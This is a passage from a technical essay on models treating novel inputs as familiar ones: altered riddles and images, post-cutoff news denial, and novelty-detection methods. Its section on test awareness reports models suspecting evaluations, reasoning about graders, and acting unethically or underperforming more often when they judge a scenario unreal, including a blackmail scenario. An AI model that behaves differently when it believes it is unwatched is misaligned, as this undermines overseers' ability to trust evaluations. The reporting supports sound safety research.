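The extra sentence is worth including when answering both versions has a lower expected loss than answering only one. Let $p$ be the probability that the user made a mistake, and count a wrong answer as a loss of 1. Answering only the question as written has an expected loss of $p$, and answering only the famous version has an expected loss of $1-p$. Answering both takes the reader a little more time, which is a loss of $c$ whichever version the user meant, so it is the best policy when $c$ is smaller than both $p$ and $1-p$. In the cowboy example, where $p$ is 5/6, the extra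 sentence is worthwhile if $c$ is less than 1/6. For "the captial of France", $p$ is practically 1, so the model should just name the capital.

This calculation treats the two possible errors as equally bad, which makes silently correcting the question look better than it is. Someone who mistypes a riddle and gets a literal answer will probably notice the mistake and ask again, but someone who deliberately changed a condition and gets the solution to the famous problem may not realise that the model ignored the change, particularly in a long piece of mathematics or a medical case. This is a reason to give the literal answer first even when the change is more likely to be a mistake than deliberate.

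The usual tests do little to reward models for pointing out that a problem resembles a famous one. Fascendini and colleagues asked for one definitive answer and set aside as ambiguous any response that offered several. Jang and colleagues graded their mathematics problems by matching the final answer. A test of whether models point out the resemblance would have to grade the answer and the remark about the famous version separately.

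## Image-reading models and objects with one changed detail

A model that fails on an altered picture might not have detected the changed detail, whereas a model that fails an altered riddle has at least received the changed words. Experiments with pictures therefore have to separate poor vision from a tendency to answer as if the object were the familiar one.

A vision-language model usually joins an image network, the vision encoder, to a language model. The encoder divides the picture into a grid and produces a list of numbers for each cell. A smaller network, the projection, converts these lists into visual tokens, which have the same format as the language model's text tokens. The language model attends to both kinds of token while it writes its answer. If the full model miscounts a rabbit's ears, the encoder may have missed an ear, the projection may have lost it, or the language model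 may have given the visual tokens too little weight.

### Rabbits with four ears

Alzahrani and colleagues made 554 edited pairs with an image generator and checked each by hand. Each edit changed how many of some part the subject had, such as a car's wheels or a giraffe's heads. Each question offered four counts, including the true one and the usual one. The researchers tested 16 models with extended reasoning switched off.

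The models averaged 91.6% on ordinary pictures and 49.5% on edited ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. The human figures are somewhat inflated, because each is based on the majority answer of 25 people who had passed a trial in which six of the ten pictures were edited. A single person who didn't expect edited pictures might do worse, but probably not by the 48 points that separate people from the models on those pictures.

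The models gave the usual count for 39.1% of the edited pictures and some other wrong number for 11.4%, so 77% of their errors were the usual count. If they had picked randomly among the three wrong options, only a third of their errors would have been the usual count. Small counting errors could also produce the usual count, since it is often one away from the true count, but such errors should be both too high and too low. When the models could write any number instead of choosing from options, about 74% of their errors were still the usual count.

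The score on ordinary pictures is a poor measure of counting, because a model can get full marks by remembering, for example, that rabbits have two ears. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score on ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but got only 47.5% of the edited ones right. Gemma-4-31B, a smaller model with downloadable weights, got 64.6% of those right. Some errors come from poor counting, since accuracy on edited pictures fell from 69% when the true count was two to 20% when it was seven or more.

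The models gave the usual count for 64–67% of pictures with parts removed, but for only 22–36% of those with parts added. Alzahrani and colleagues suggest that missing parts are easier to overlook. Another possible reason is that parts are often hidden in ordinary photographs, while extra parts rarely appear. A dog seen from the side may show three legs because the fourth is behind another, and "four" is then the right answer. The counted parts in these pictures were fully visible, so "four" was wrong, but a model could have learned to give the usual count from pictures in which it was right.

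Results also varied by subject, with the models giving the usual count for 73% of edited bugs but only 9% of edited houses and other buildings. A model has less basis for predicting a particular number for a building, because cottages vary in how many chimneys they have, while a spider has eight legs.

### Earlier and later scores

*Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) reports a more extreme version of the failure in five models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test pictures included a chicken with three legs and an Adidas logo with four stripes. All five models answered every question about the unaltered subjects correctly, but they averaged 17.05% accuracy on the altered ones, where 75.70% of their answers fitted the familiar version. Their accuracy on animals with an extra leg was 2.1%, so adding a part doesn't always make the change easier to notice.

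The models were also confident. The researchers asked two of them each question five times, and these models gave their most frequent answer 93% of the time. Their average stated confidence was 91%, although only 18% of their answers were correct.

Later models did better on the same test, but not consistently. GPT-5 scored 30.72% and Grok 4 scored 17.71%. GPT-5 correctly answered 85% of the questions about altered chess and xiangqi (Chinese chess) positions but only 5% of those about animals with an extra leg. The 2026 models in CounterCount scored much higher on average, but its pictures and questions are different, so the gap between the two averages doesn't measure progress.

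The effect of model size is also unclear. In Vo and colleagues' tests, the larger of two models in the same family gave the familiar answer more often. Alzahrani and colleagues found the opposite in every family with downloadable weights except one.

A model can also learn the familiar case from the picture itself. Vo and colleagues invented grids, which the models therefore can't have memorised, in which the number of marks per cell followed a simple pattern. They then changed one cell and asked models how many marks it contained. The models were right 22% of the time, and 56% of their wrong answers fitted the pattern of the surrounding cells.

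### Five attempts to change the answer

Alzahrani and colleagues tried five changes to find out what makes models give the usual count. The table shows the average effect of each change on edited pictures, in percentage points.

| Change | Models | Correct answers | Usual-count answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject's name hidden | 16 | almost no change | almost no change |
| Surroundings blurred | 16 | +4.3 | −4.8 |
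| Warning about altered pictures | 16 | +4.3 | −4.8 |
| Extended reasoning switched on | 4 | +3.8 | −3.2 |
| Attention redirected | 14 | +3.3 | −4.0 |

Replacing words such as "parrot" in the question with "animal" had no effect, so the name in the question doesn't trigger the error. The model could still have learned from text, rather than from pictures, that parrots have two legs, and applied that after recognising the parrot in the image.

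For the second test, they kept the counted parts sharp and blurred everything else. The improvement suggests that recognising the subject contributes to the error. The test probably understates this effect, since a model can still recognise a bird from a sharp leg or feather. Vo and colleagues removed the background, which raised accuracy from 17% to 38% and cut familiar answers from 76% to 35%. Familiar answers fell by about twice as much as correct answers rose, so other wrong answers replaced many of them.

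The warning said that some pictures were digitally altered and that models should count only what they saw. A model that was only making a sensible assumption about ordinary pictures should then have dropped it, but average accuracy rose only to 53.8%. Similarly, telling a model that a maths problem contained no typing errors closed only part of the gap.

As a stronger hint, Vo and colleagues gave o4-mini and GPT-4.1 correctly labelled images of one normal and one five-legged animal, along with a statement that the animal in the question had an unusual number of legs. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 10% to 61%. The share of o4-mini's answers that gave the usual count fell from 97% to 13%, but its accuracy reached only 8%. Some of its responses suggested that the example labels might be wrong, much as other models' responses treated an unusual condition as a typing error.

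Extended reasoning helped about as much as the warning, but this result comes from a single run of four models. Vo and colleagues found that accuracy on some of their questions rose to about 40% as reasoning got longer, then fell. Harder pictures may lead to longer reasoning, so the fall doesn't prove that the extra reasoning caused the errors.

For the last test, the researchers changed the language model's attention directly. Attention gives each token $j$ a score $z_j$, and a softmax turns the scores into weights. Adding $\log \alpha$ to the scores of the tokens in a region $T$ changes the weight of each of those tokens to

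$$\frac{\alpha e^{z_j}}{\alpha\sum_{k \in T} e^{z_k} + \sum_{k \notin T} e^{z_k}}$$

If the rabbit's ears had 10% of the attention, $\alpha = 3$ would raise their share to 25%. The researchers applied this increase in the 5% to 10% of attention units that already focused most on the counted parts. In some versions, they also hid the rest of the picture from those units.

This is a diagnostic test rather than a practical remedy, because someone first has to mark where the ears are. The average gain is also an optimistic estimate, because it uses the best of the 12 settings tried for each model.

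Each change closed at most about a tenth of the gap between ordinary and edited pictures.

### Information that the model has but hardly uses

Redirecting a model's attention gives it no new information about the picture, so any answer corrected this way must depend on information the model already had. Alzahrani and colleagues also measured attention without changing it. In one model, the counted parts received 35% more attention when the answer was right than when it was wrong, and in another they received 20% more. These differences alone don't show that low attention causes errors, but the redirection test suggests that it causes some.

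Vo and colleagues looked for the missing information with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's internal numbers. They used a small vision-language model, LLaVA-OneVision-S, and 6,594 pictures of mammals with four or five legs. If the probe can tell the four-legged mammals from the five-legged ones, the numbers it receives must contain information that distinguishes them.

| Where the answer comes from | Four or five legs | Four or five rectangles |
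|---|---|---|
| Probe on the vision encoder | 95.3% | 99.4% |
| Probe after the projection | 91.2% | 98.4% |
| Probe on the language model's last layer | 89.1% | 100.0% |
| The model's own answer | 49.7% | 65.5% |

The model's answers about animals were no better than chance, because it answered "four" for 99.4% of the five-legged animals. Yet the probe could classify most of the pictures correctly using the language model's last layer. Vo and colleagues conclude that the encoder detects the extra leg and the language model overrides this information with memorized knowledge.

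The first half of that conclusion has better support than the second. The model also did poorly on rectangles, which have no usual number, so it failed to use available information even without a familiar answer to compete with it. The probe also had the advantage of being trained on thousands of labelled examples of exactly this distinction. If only the five-legged pictures had gone through an image editor, as in the main test, the probe might have detected traces of editing rather than the number of legs.

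Models trained to point at objects provide more practical evidence. Moondream-2B, a very small model by current standards, marks the position of each leg, and the program then counts the marks. It scored 74% on the animals with an extra leg, against 2% for the five larger models. Molmo-72B scored 90% on the animals when it used pointing, but the model itself determined when to point, and those pictures may have been easier. Pointing doesn't work for every kind of image, since Moondream-2B got 17% of the altered logos right and none of the patterned grids.

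Training models to count also helps, within limits. In *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026), two small Qwen models initially got none of the altered animals right. After training on simple computer-drawn birds and four-legged animals, they got 22% to 35% right, depending on the model and training method. Their gains on other altered objects were smaller and less consistent.

### Optical illusions that are not there

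In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal circles look unequal because of the circles around them. For *The Illusion-Illusion*, Ullman (2024) drew a version in which one circle really was bigger, along with nine other pictures that resembled famous illusions but were what they seemed. One showed an ordinary duck instead of the drawing that can be seen as either a duck or a rabbit.

The three leading models in the test, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini, usually recognised the real illusions but also treated most of the false ones as illusions. When the question began "In the following visual illusion", they treated nearly all of the false ones as illusions. This is less troubling, because the user had wrongly called the image an illusion.

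Ullman suggests that the models match a picture to similar ones from training, and compares this with their failures on altered puzzles. But the models' answers also described illusions in some plain control pictures that he had not designed to resemble an illusion. Questions such as "Which is bigger, the blue circle or the red circle?" often accompany illusions, so the wording alone may have prompted these answers.

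Vo and colleagues found the same pattern in most of the models they tested on six illusions and on versions altered to reverse the correct answer. GPT-4.1 answered 92% of the originals and 5% of the altered versions correctly. It gave the famous answer almost every time, so its average was about 49%, close to the score expected from guessing on yes-or-no questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an exception, with 43% on the originals and 66% on the altered versions.

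### Wrong first beliefs in interactive puzzles

A model that answers one question about one picture has no chance to discover its mistake. *TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, November 2026) tested models on 125 visual puzzles of the kind websites use to tell people from programs. The model clicks and drags on the screen and receives a new screenshot after each move, so it has a chance to notice a mistake. People solved 94.1% of the puzzles, and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 74.1%.

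The researchers examined the written reasoning behind 293 failed attempts by Kimi K3 and two Qwen3.8 models. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled the attempts, and a researcher who checked 50 of them agreed with 92% of the labels. In 68% of the attempts, the wrong belief that decided the outcome appeared within the first two steps. The reasoning contained doubts about that belief in 89% of attempts, but the models abandoned it in only 7.5%. The models reached the correct solution in 58 attempts but returned to their original mistake in 36 of those.

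In 66% of the failed attempts, the model relied on supposed experience of how such puzzles work. One puzzle asked for the three toys behind a red cylinder. Qwen3.8-Max considered whether a purple ball was on top of the cylinder, which would have left exactly three toys behind it. This reading was correct, but the model rejected it, writing "I recall in these toy CAPTCHAS, stacking doesn't happen", and selected the ball.

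The models seem to fall back on a familiar kind of puzzle, but their supposed experience with it may be a justification rather than the cause. They cited that experience in 89% of the attempts in which they worked out a correct solution and then rejected it, but in only 16% of those in which they never questioned their first belief. A separate analysis of the three strongest models found a simpler cause for 57% of failures: misreading the screen, most often by misjudging depth.

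Ding and colleagues divided each model's failed attempts into four groups by the length of the reasoning. The share in which the model appealed to experience rose from 41% in the shortest group to 85% in the longest, and the share in which it reported a detail that wasn't on the screen rose from 58% to 85%.

Any behaviour is more likely to appear at least once in a longer text, and difficult puzzles may produce both long reasoning and bad arguments. The sample also leaves out every attempt in which a model corrected its first belief and solved the puzzle, so it can't show how often reasoning leads to that result.

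When the researchers instead varied the reasoning effort of four other models, three improved with more effort. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gained the most, solving 74.4% of the puzzles at the highest setting and 29.6% at the lowest. GPT-6 Sol improved by 24 percentage points, to 52.8%, and GPT-6 Astra by 16, to 83.2%. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved roughly 30% to 34% at every setting.

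## New events and real situations taken for errors or tests

A language model's training data end on a date called its training cutoff, and everything that happens afterwards is new to it. The model also has no clock, so unless the prompt gives the date or the model can look it up, it has to guess the date from old text. *LLMLagBench* (2025) estimates a model's cutoff by asking it 1,713 questions about news events from the previous five years and looking for the date when its accuracy changes.

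To a model trained on text from before a surprising event, a true report of the event most closely resembles false ones. Before January 2026, a sentence announcing that the United States had captured the president of Venezuela could appear only in fiction, speculation or false reports, so a model trained on older text has seen such sentences only where they were untrue.

### Denying the date and the news

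In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy got access to Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release and told it that the year was 2025. The model had trained on data through 2024 and had no internet connection at first. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that its replies accused Karpathy of trickery. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* reports that it kept rejecting his attempts to prove the date until a Google search changed its answer. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* quotes its reaction, "a massive case of temporal shock". All three articles describe the same conversation, so they count as one anecdote.

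US forces captured Nicolás Maduro on 3 January 2026, and within hours the magazine Wired asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity, which advertises answers drawn from the web in real time, said such sensational claims "likely originate from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios rather than factual events". CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) quotes both answers and reports that the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, asked ChatGPT the same question two days after the raid. This time ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly.

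The version of ChatGPT that Wired used had a cutoff of September 2024, but it could search. Searching is slow and expensive, so routing software decides which questions chatbots search for. CJR blames that decision rather than the cutoff. Perplexity's spokesperson told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and used less computation on it. If that is right, software mistook a genuine question about the news for a familiar kind of abuse before the model answered.

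The chatbots had old information because they did not run a search, but that does not explain why they denied the event. A model with a 2024 cutoff could have written that it had no record of a capture. We can still learn little from these denials about how models weigh evidence, because ChatGPT had apparently seen no report of the raid when it answered, whereas Gemini 3 had at least seen Karpathy's attempted proofs.

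*Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a forum post from February 2026, describes how Gemini 3 Pro handled search results. Its author asked who leads the US Department of War, and the model correctly named Pete Hegseth. In its visible reasoning, however, it treated the results as a sign of "alternate reality or satire". In its reasoning on another question, it described the results as "almost certainly simulated" and took the date in its instructions as further evidence of a test. The model nearly always reached a reasonable answer, so the main harm was wasted computation. These are one user's examples and can't establish an error rate.

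### Models that reject correct evidence

In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,995 true claims about events from 2024 and 2025, all after the training cutoffs of the seven models they tested. They kept only claims that the models judged false without evidence. They then supplied evidence from the news sources that Wikipedia cites for each event, and counted how often the models still called the claim false.

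In a second test, they did the reverse, giving a model falsified evidence about older claims it had judged correctly every time they asked.

| Model | Still denied a true new event, given correct evidence | Gave up a consistent, correct answer, given false evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 3% | 70% |
| Qwen3-32B | 11% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 43% | 28% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 44% | 60% |
| Mistral-7B | 64% | 28% |
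| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74% | 44% |
| Phi-4 | 75% | 51% |

The second column suggests that Llama3-8B mostly accepts whatever it is given, which could explain its excellent score in the first. Every new claim was true, so a model that accepted all of them would have scored perfectly. Tending to reject claims isn't reliable protection against false evidence either, since Phi-4 rejected most true reports and still accepted about half of the false evidence. Some of the news sources may have supported their claims poorly, but all seven models were given the same claims, so that can't easily explain differences this large.

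Sun and colleagues also gave the models accurate evidence about older claims that they had consistently got wrong, which helps show whether the models distrusted new events in particular or any evidence against their first answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected 44% of these errors but only 29% of its consistent errors about new events, and Phi-4 showed a similar drop. The other five models corrected errors about new events at least as often as errors about old ones. A specific distrust of new events therefore seems to occur in some models rather than being a general consequence of having a training cutoff. The comparison is rough because the old and new claims came from different collections, and all seven models are well behind those of late 2026. Within the Llama 3 family, the 70-billion-parameter model was much better than the small one at accepting correct evidence while resisting false evidence.

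Models can also reject facts that are unusual but not new. *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos* (2026) reports that a language model judging videos by their content alone was too sceptical of rare but genuine events. In one case it treated 29 February 2024 as a nonexistent date, which contributed to its labelling a genuine video as fake.

*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) describes the same reaction to facts that researchers had added by further training, such as "The official language of Japan is Swedish". Some models gave the new answer when they replied immediately, but when they reasoned first, they recalled the new fact, labelled it "fictional" and went back to what they had learned in pretraining. Their judgement about the world was correct, but the behaviour resembles the input distrust that models show in altered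 puzzles. A model that rejects the claim about Japan because it is implausible may reject a report of a real coup for the same reason.

Scepticism about the Maduro story also had some basis. The capture was real, but many photographs of it were fake, and EBU's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* used a watermark detector to trace some to Google's image tools. Commenters on the forum post wondered whether Gemini's suspicious responses were a side effect of training against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model reads. A model that accepted every startling web page as true would be easy for attackers to manipulate.

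A developer can at least make explicit how much a model should trust each source. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) proposes stating a prior for how far to believe retrieved text, learning a confidence for each fact the model recalls, and keeping both sources in the answer. Someone still has to choose the prior, which should be higher for an encyclopedia than for a rumour.

### Treating a real situation as a test

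In its reasoning about simulated search results, Gemini questioned whether the situation itself was real, not just whether a fact was true. There is good reason to consider this possibility, since developers constantly test models with invented emergencies, frauds and temptations.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) measured how well OpenAI's GPT-5.2 separates tests from real use. They showed the model complete transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group of standard evaluations as tests, along with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. Many of the mislabelled conversations did resemble tests, because they involved people informally trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

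Asking a model whether it is being tested may prompt a suspicion that would not otherwise arise. Williams and colleagues instead searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. They found such statements in 0.018% of real conversations (about 1 in 5,600), compared with 1.2% and 26.8% in two groups of actual alignment tests. Not every model shows such a gap. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that the Beam model produced statements of suspicion about as often on most of its developer's safety tests as on real prompts. The exception was attempts to trick it into breaking its rules, where noticing the trick may be useful.

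Models can also register a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that linear probes, like those that distinguished five-legged animals from four-legged ones, could separate test prompts from real ones better than chance in all six models examined. A blog post by the company remio, *Claude Mythos Suspected It Was Being Tested in 29% of Sessions*, cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the developer's account of how it tested the model. In about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, the model's internals showed signs that it suspected a test, even where its text did not.

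Those transcripts came from tests, so the suspicion was correct. The models in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) were also in an experiment, and they gave a probability of 15% to 55% to being in a test even when their instructions said they were talking to real users. The result without any instructions is more informative. The probability was about the same or higher, so these models don't seem to assume real use by default.

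### Recalling what earlier tests rewarded

Some models go further and reason about what similar tests required. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examined this in o3. In one scenario about falsifying logs, the model wrote, "Historically tasks of this game revolve around ethical decision." In others it referred to "similar tasks" that may never have existed. During one stretch of capabilities-only training, whose tasks included no alignment tests, the share of alignment tests in which o3 stated that it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%.

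Google DeepMind's *Models May Behave Worse When Eval Aware* gives a clearer example of a model basing its answer on a familiar case. In one invented scenario, an AI system working for a company learns from emails that an executive is about to delete it and is having an affair. In its reasoning, Gemini compared this scenario to hacking contests and attack exercises in which "the goal is for the AI to exhibit self-preservation and blackmail the user".

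The effect on behaviour depends on which familiar case the model picks. Google DeepMind used another language model to sort Gemini's reasoning by the kind of situation Gemini described. Gemini acted unethically less often than usual when it described a trap or a safety test, and more often when it described a puzzle or a simulation without consequences. These effects largely cancelled out, so Gemini acted unethically almost as often in runs with clear suspicion as it did overall.

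This is a correlation, and the appeal to puzzles could be an excuse for an action the model was already likely to take, as the recalled "experience" of CAPTCHA puzzles may have been. Google DeepMind doubts this because these tests score actions, so the excuse would not benefit the model. That argument seems weaker the more training also rewards finding a way to complete the task, because a model could then learn to produce whatever reasoning leads to completing it.

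Results for other models are mixed. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (2026) reports that the model states much more suspicion than earlier models did, but that the effects on its behaviour are only modest. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues that also found a limited effect. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that o3's reasoning about graders and its bad behaviour could rise or fall together. Between the capabilities training and the released model, both nearly vanished in the log scenario, but in a scenario that tempts the model to underperform deliberately, reasoning about graders rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of samples and bad behaviour from 1.7% to 10.8%.

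All these changes in behaviour occurred in invented scenarios. They show what a model may do once it treats a situation as unreal, but not how often it does so in a real one. There is little direct evidence on that. In a sample of real ChatGPT traffic, Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed reasoning about graders or oversight in about 0.03% of the model's turns, and the model did not show awareness that it was in real use in any of those turns.

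### A base rate that stops being true

How much a suspicion is worth depends on the base rate $b$, the share of situations that really are tests. Take GPT-5.2's figures, and suppose it labels 99% of tests and 5.38% of real situations as tests. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{test} \mid \text{labelled a test}) = \frac{0.99\,b}{0.99\,b + 0.0538\,(1-b)}$$

Suppose 99% of the strange scenarios in training were tests or fiction, so that a model's "test" label was right 99.9% of the time. The model would be right to trust that label during training. If only 1% of strange situations after release are tests, the label will be right about 16% of the time, but a model that still assumes the old base rate will be 99.9% sure of it. The real figure would probably be lower than 16%, because a genuine fraud looks more like a test than an ordinary chat does. If the model labelled half of real strange situations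 as tests, the label would be right only 2% of the time.

More evidence may not correct the error quickly. To bring the 99.9% down to even odds, the model would need evidence that is about 1,800 times more likely in a real situation than in a test. Realistic names, dates and emails don't provide that, because people who design tests include them too.

Both base rates are invented. For the rarest situations, tests may outnumber real cases even after release, so a sceptical model's estimate that it is probably being tested could be correct. Few office assistants ever uncover a fraud, for example, but a developer can run one simulated fraud thousands of times.

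It still wouldn't justify acting as if nothing were at stake. Suppose that treating a test as real causes a loss of 1, and treating a real fraud as a game causes a loss of 1,000. The model should then act as though the situation is real whenever the probability that it is exceeds about 0.1%. Using the base rate from training, the model puts that probability at 0.05% and treats the situation as a game, but with the base rate after release the probability would be 84%.

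## Detecting inputs that a model has misread as familiar

When a model mistakes a new input for a familiar one, its answer looks like any other, so people need another way to notice the error. A novelty detector scores each input and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold that an engineer has chosen.

Researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC, the probability that a random new input gets a higher novelty score than a random familiar one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and chance is 0.5. Below 0.5, the detector usually scores new inputs as less novel than familiar ones.

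### Scores computed from the outputs

The simplest detector raises an alarm when a classifier's highest softmax probability is low:

$$s(x) = \max_k p_k$$

An alarm triggered by low confidence can't catch a model misreading a new input as a familiar one, because the model's confidence is then no lower than on ordinary inputs. For example, if a digit classifier labels a capital B as "8" with 98% confidence, the alarm doesn't go off.

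The energy score uses the logits before the softmax divides them by their total:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{f_k}$$

High energy suggests a new input. If an image gives "8" a logit of 6 and every other digit 0, its energy is −6.0. If all ten logits are 10 lower, the energy is 4.0, although the highest probability is 98% in both cases. The energy score therefore retains something much like the evidence, which Bayes' rule divides out. It can flag an image that matches every digit poorly, but it may miss a B, which has both loops of an 8 and can get logits as large as a real 8 does.

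Output scores also depend on things other than novelty. Li and colleagues studied ImageNet pictures that show several objects, where more than one label is correct. Classifiers were unsure about these familiar pictures, and output scores separated them from new objects with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Classifiers were as confident about pictures of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, as about ordinary pictures. Across 14 image classifiers, thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar pictures also accepted more than 60% of new ones on average.

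Acceptance rates were even higher, above 90%, for a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. But one of the two "new" datasets poses the same task with the same three labels, so accepting its examples may have been correct.

### Distances between inner features

Other detectors use the features that a network computes just before its logits. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features $z$ are from the nearest class average $\mu_c$:

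$$d(x) = \min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)$$

The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records how much the features normally vary within a class and how they vary together. If two unrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, a deviation of 2 adds 1 to the distance if it is in the first feature and 16 if it is in the second. A nearest-neighbour detector measures the distance from $z$ to the closest training examples instead of to the averages.

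Both kinds of detector fail when the network has never learned the features that distinguish new inputs from familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, and using the Mahalanobis distance to detect the dogs gave an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance.

Even when the features contain the difference between new and familiar inputs, a distance measure can miss it because of irrelevant variation. On ImageNet, Li and colleagues kept only the directions in feature space that best separated one collection of new pictures from familiar ones. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average, but directions chosen for one collection could make detection worse on others. An engineer who doesn't know what the new inputs will be can't choose directions this way.

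Most of these detectors come from research on image classifiers, and they may not work elsewhere. *MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) tested 15 of them on networks that predict physical properties of materials, such as stiffness. It held back one kind of material at a time, for example nitrides or cubic crystals. The best detector averaged an AUROC of 0.531. A simple classifier trained on labelled examples of both familiar and held-back materials averaged only 0.543, so in most cases the features held little information that even a well-informed detector could easily use.

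The practical harm was smaller than those figures suggest. In 111 of the 264 comparisons, the networks predicted the held-back materials at least as accurately as the familiar ones, so failing to flag the held-back materials as new would have mattered little.

### Likelihood

A generative model can estimate the probability density $p(x)$ of an input, and a detector can use

$$s(x) = -\log p(x)$$

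as its novelty score. This looks like the obvious remedy for a model that ignores low evidence, but it can go badly wrong. Graham, Nachev and colleagues (2022), in *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection*, trained a generative model on CIFAR-10 photographs and tested it on photographs of house numbers. The AUROC was 0.06, which means that a house number got a higher likelihood than a CIFAR-10 photograph about 94% of the time.

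One proposed explanation is that simple images get high likelihoods because their pixels are easy to predict from one another. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) finds that an input's complexity also strongly affects diffusion models' likelihoods, and corrects for this with a likelihood ratio.

Another proposal is to flag inputs with unusually high likelihoods as well as those with unusually low ones. In the tests by Graham and colleagues, this raised the AUROC to 0.89 on house numbers but lowered it from 0.52 to 0.40 on celebrity faces.

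Li and colleagues make a more basic objection, which applies even if the model's density for familiar inputs is exact. Suppose readings follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for familiar inputs and on 2 for new ones. A detector using the exact density flags readings far from 0 in either direction, and its AUROC is 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far below 0, gives lower likelihoods to higher readings. Its AUROC is 0.92, the best any detector can achieve here.

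The best detector compares two densities:

$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{new})}{p(x \mid \text{familiar})}$$

Zhang and Wischik argue in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* that likelihood ratios are the principled way to detect novelty, rather than a patch for bad density models. But someone still has to specify what new inputs would look like, as with a "none of these" option.

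### Reconstruction error, step by step

A diffusion model trained on familiar images will tend to pull an unfamiliar one towards them. Reconstruction error uses that pull as the signal:

1. Add a chosen amount of noise to the input.
2. Let the diffusion model restore a clean image.
3. Measure how far the restored image is from the original input.
4. Repeat this at several noise levels, compare each result with the usual one for familiar images, and average.

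For one noise level $\sigma$ and a denoiser $D$, the score is

$$s(x) = \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\,\|D(x+\sigma\epsilon)-x\|^2$$

where $\epsilon$ is random noise of standard size. The receiver on the wire shows why this can work. It turns a reading of 10 volts into 1 volt, and the answer "1 volt" looks normal by itself. Comparing it with the input reveals a change of 9 volts.

If an image has too little noise added, the model has hardly anything to restore and returns almost any image intact, but too much noise leaves nothing of the input and the model generates a new picture. Graham and colleagues therefore made 100 reconstructions, each from a different noise level. With a model trained on house numbers, familiar pictures stayed recognisable up to a little over halfway along the noise scale, while unfamiliar ones began to change after a tenth of it.

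This method had an AUROC of 0.98 on the pair where likelihood had 0.06. Models trained on one type of medical scan detected the other types with scores of at least 0.99, though telling a hand X-ray from a head scan is much easier than finding an unusual lesion.

The result on house numbers also depended on how the researchers measured the change. Squared pixel error alone had an AUROC of only 0.40. Comparing the two images using features from another network, trained on a large and varied collection of photographs, gave 0.985. So some of the success came from outside knowledge about images, as well as from the pull towards the training set.

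### When new inputs are easier to restore

Reconstruction error can be lower for new inputs than for familiar ones, making the new inputs look more familiar. Suppose the machine on the wire gets stuck at 0.5 volts, and a detector adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 volt before applying the ideal denoiser for signals of 0 and 1. With that much noise, the denoiser can hardly distinguish 0 from 1 and mostly returns values near the middle. The average squared error is 0.20 for the real signals and 0.04 for the stuck one. With noise of 0.1 volts, the order reverses, and the errors are practically 0 for the real signals and 0.21 for the stuck one.

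Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, prove a general version of this. For the best possible denoiser, the average score of new inputs minus that of familiar inputs equals

$$B + M, \qquad M \ge 0$$

$B$ is how much harder the new inputs are to denoise, even for a denoiser built specially for them. $M$ is the extra error from using the wrong denoiser. If the new inputs are much easier to denoise, as plain images often are, $B$ is negative and can outweigh $M$.

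As a second measurement, their detector nudges the noisy input in 32 random directions and records how strongly the network's intermediate features respond. The stuck signal shows why this might help. At low noise, the receiver's output changes steeply around 0.5 volts and hardly at all near 1 volt, so a small nudge reveals that the reading lies between two explanations.

The table gives the AUROC of both methods on some of the 12 pairs of image collections that Javid and colleagues tested.

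| Trained on | New pictures | Reconstruction error | Both measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity faces | CIFAR-10 | 0.922 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.944 | 0.986 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.618 | 0.876 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.462 | 0.657 |
| CIFAR-100 | Celebrity faces | 0.496 | 0.544 |
| Average of all 12 pairs | | 0.817 | 0.897 |

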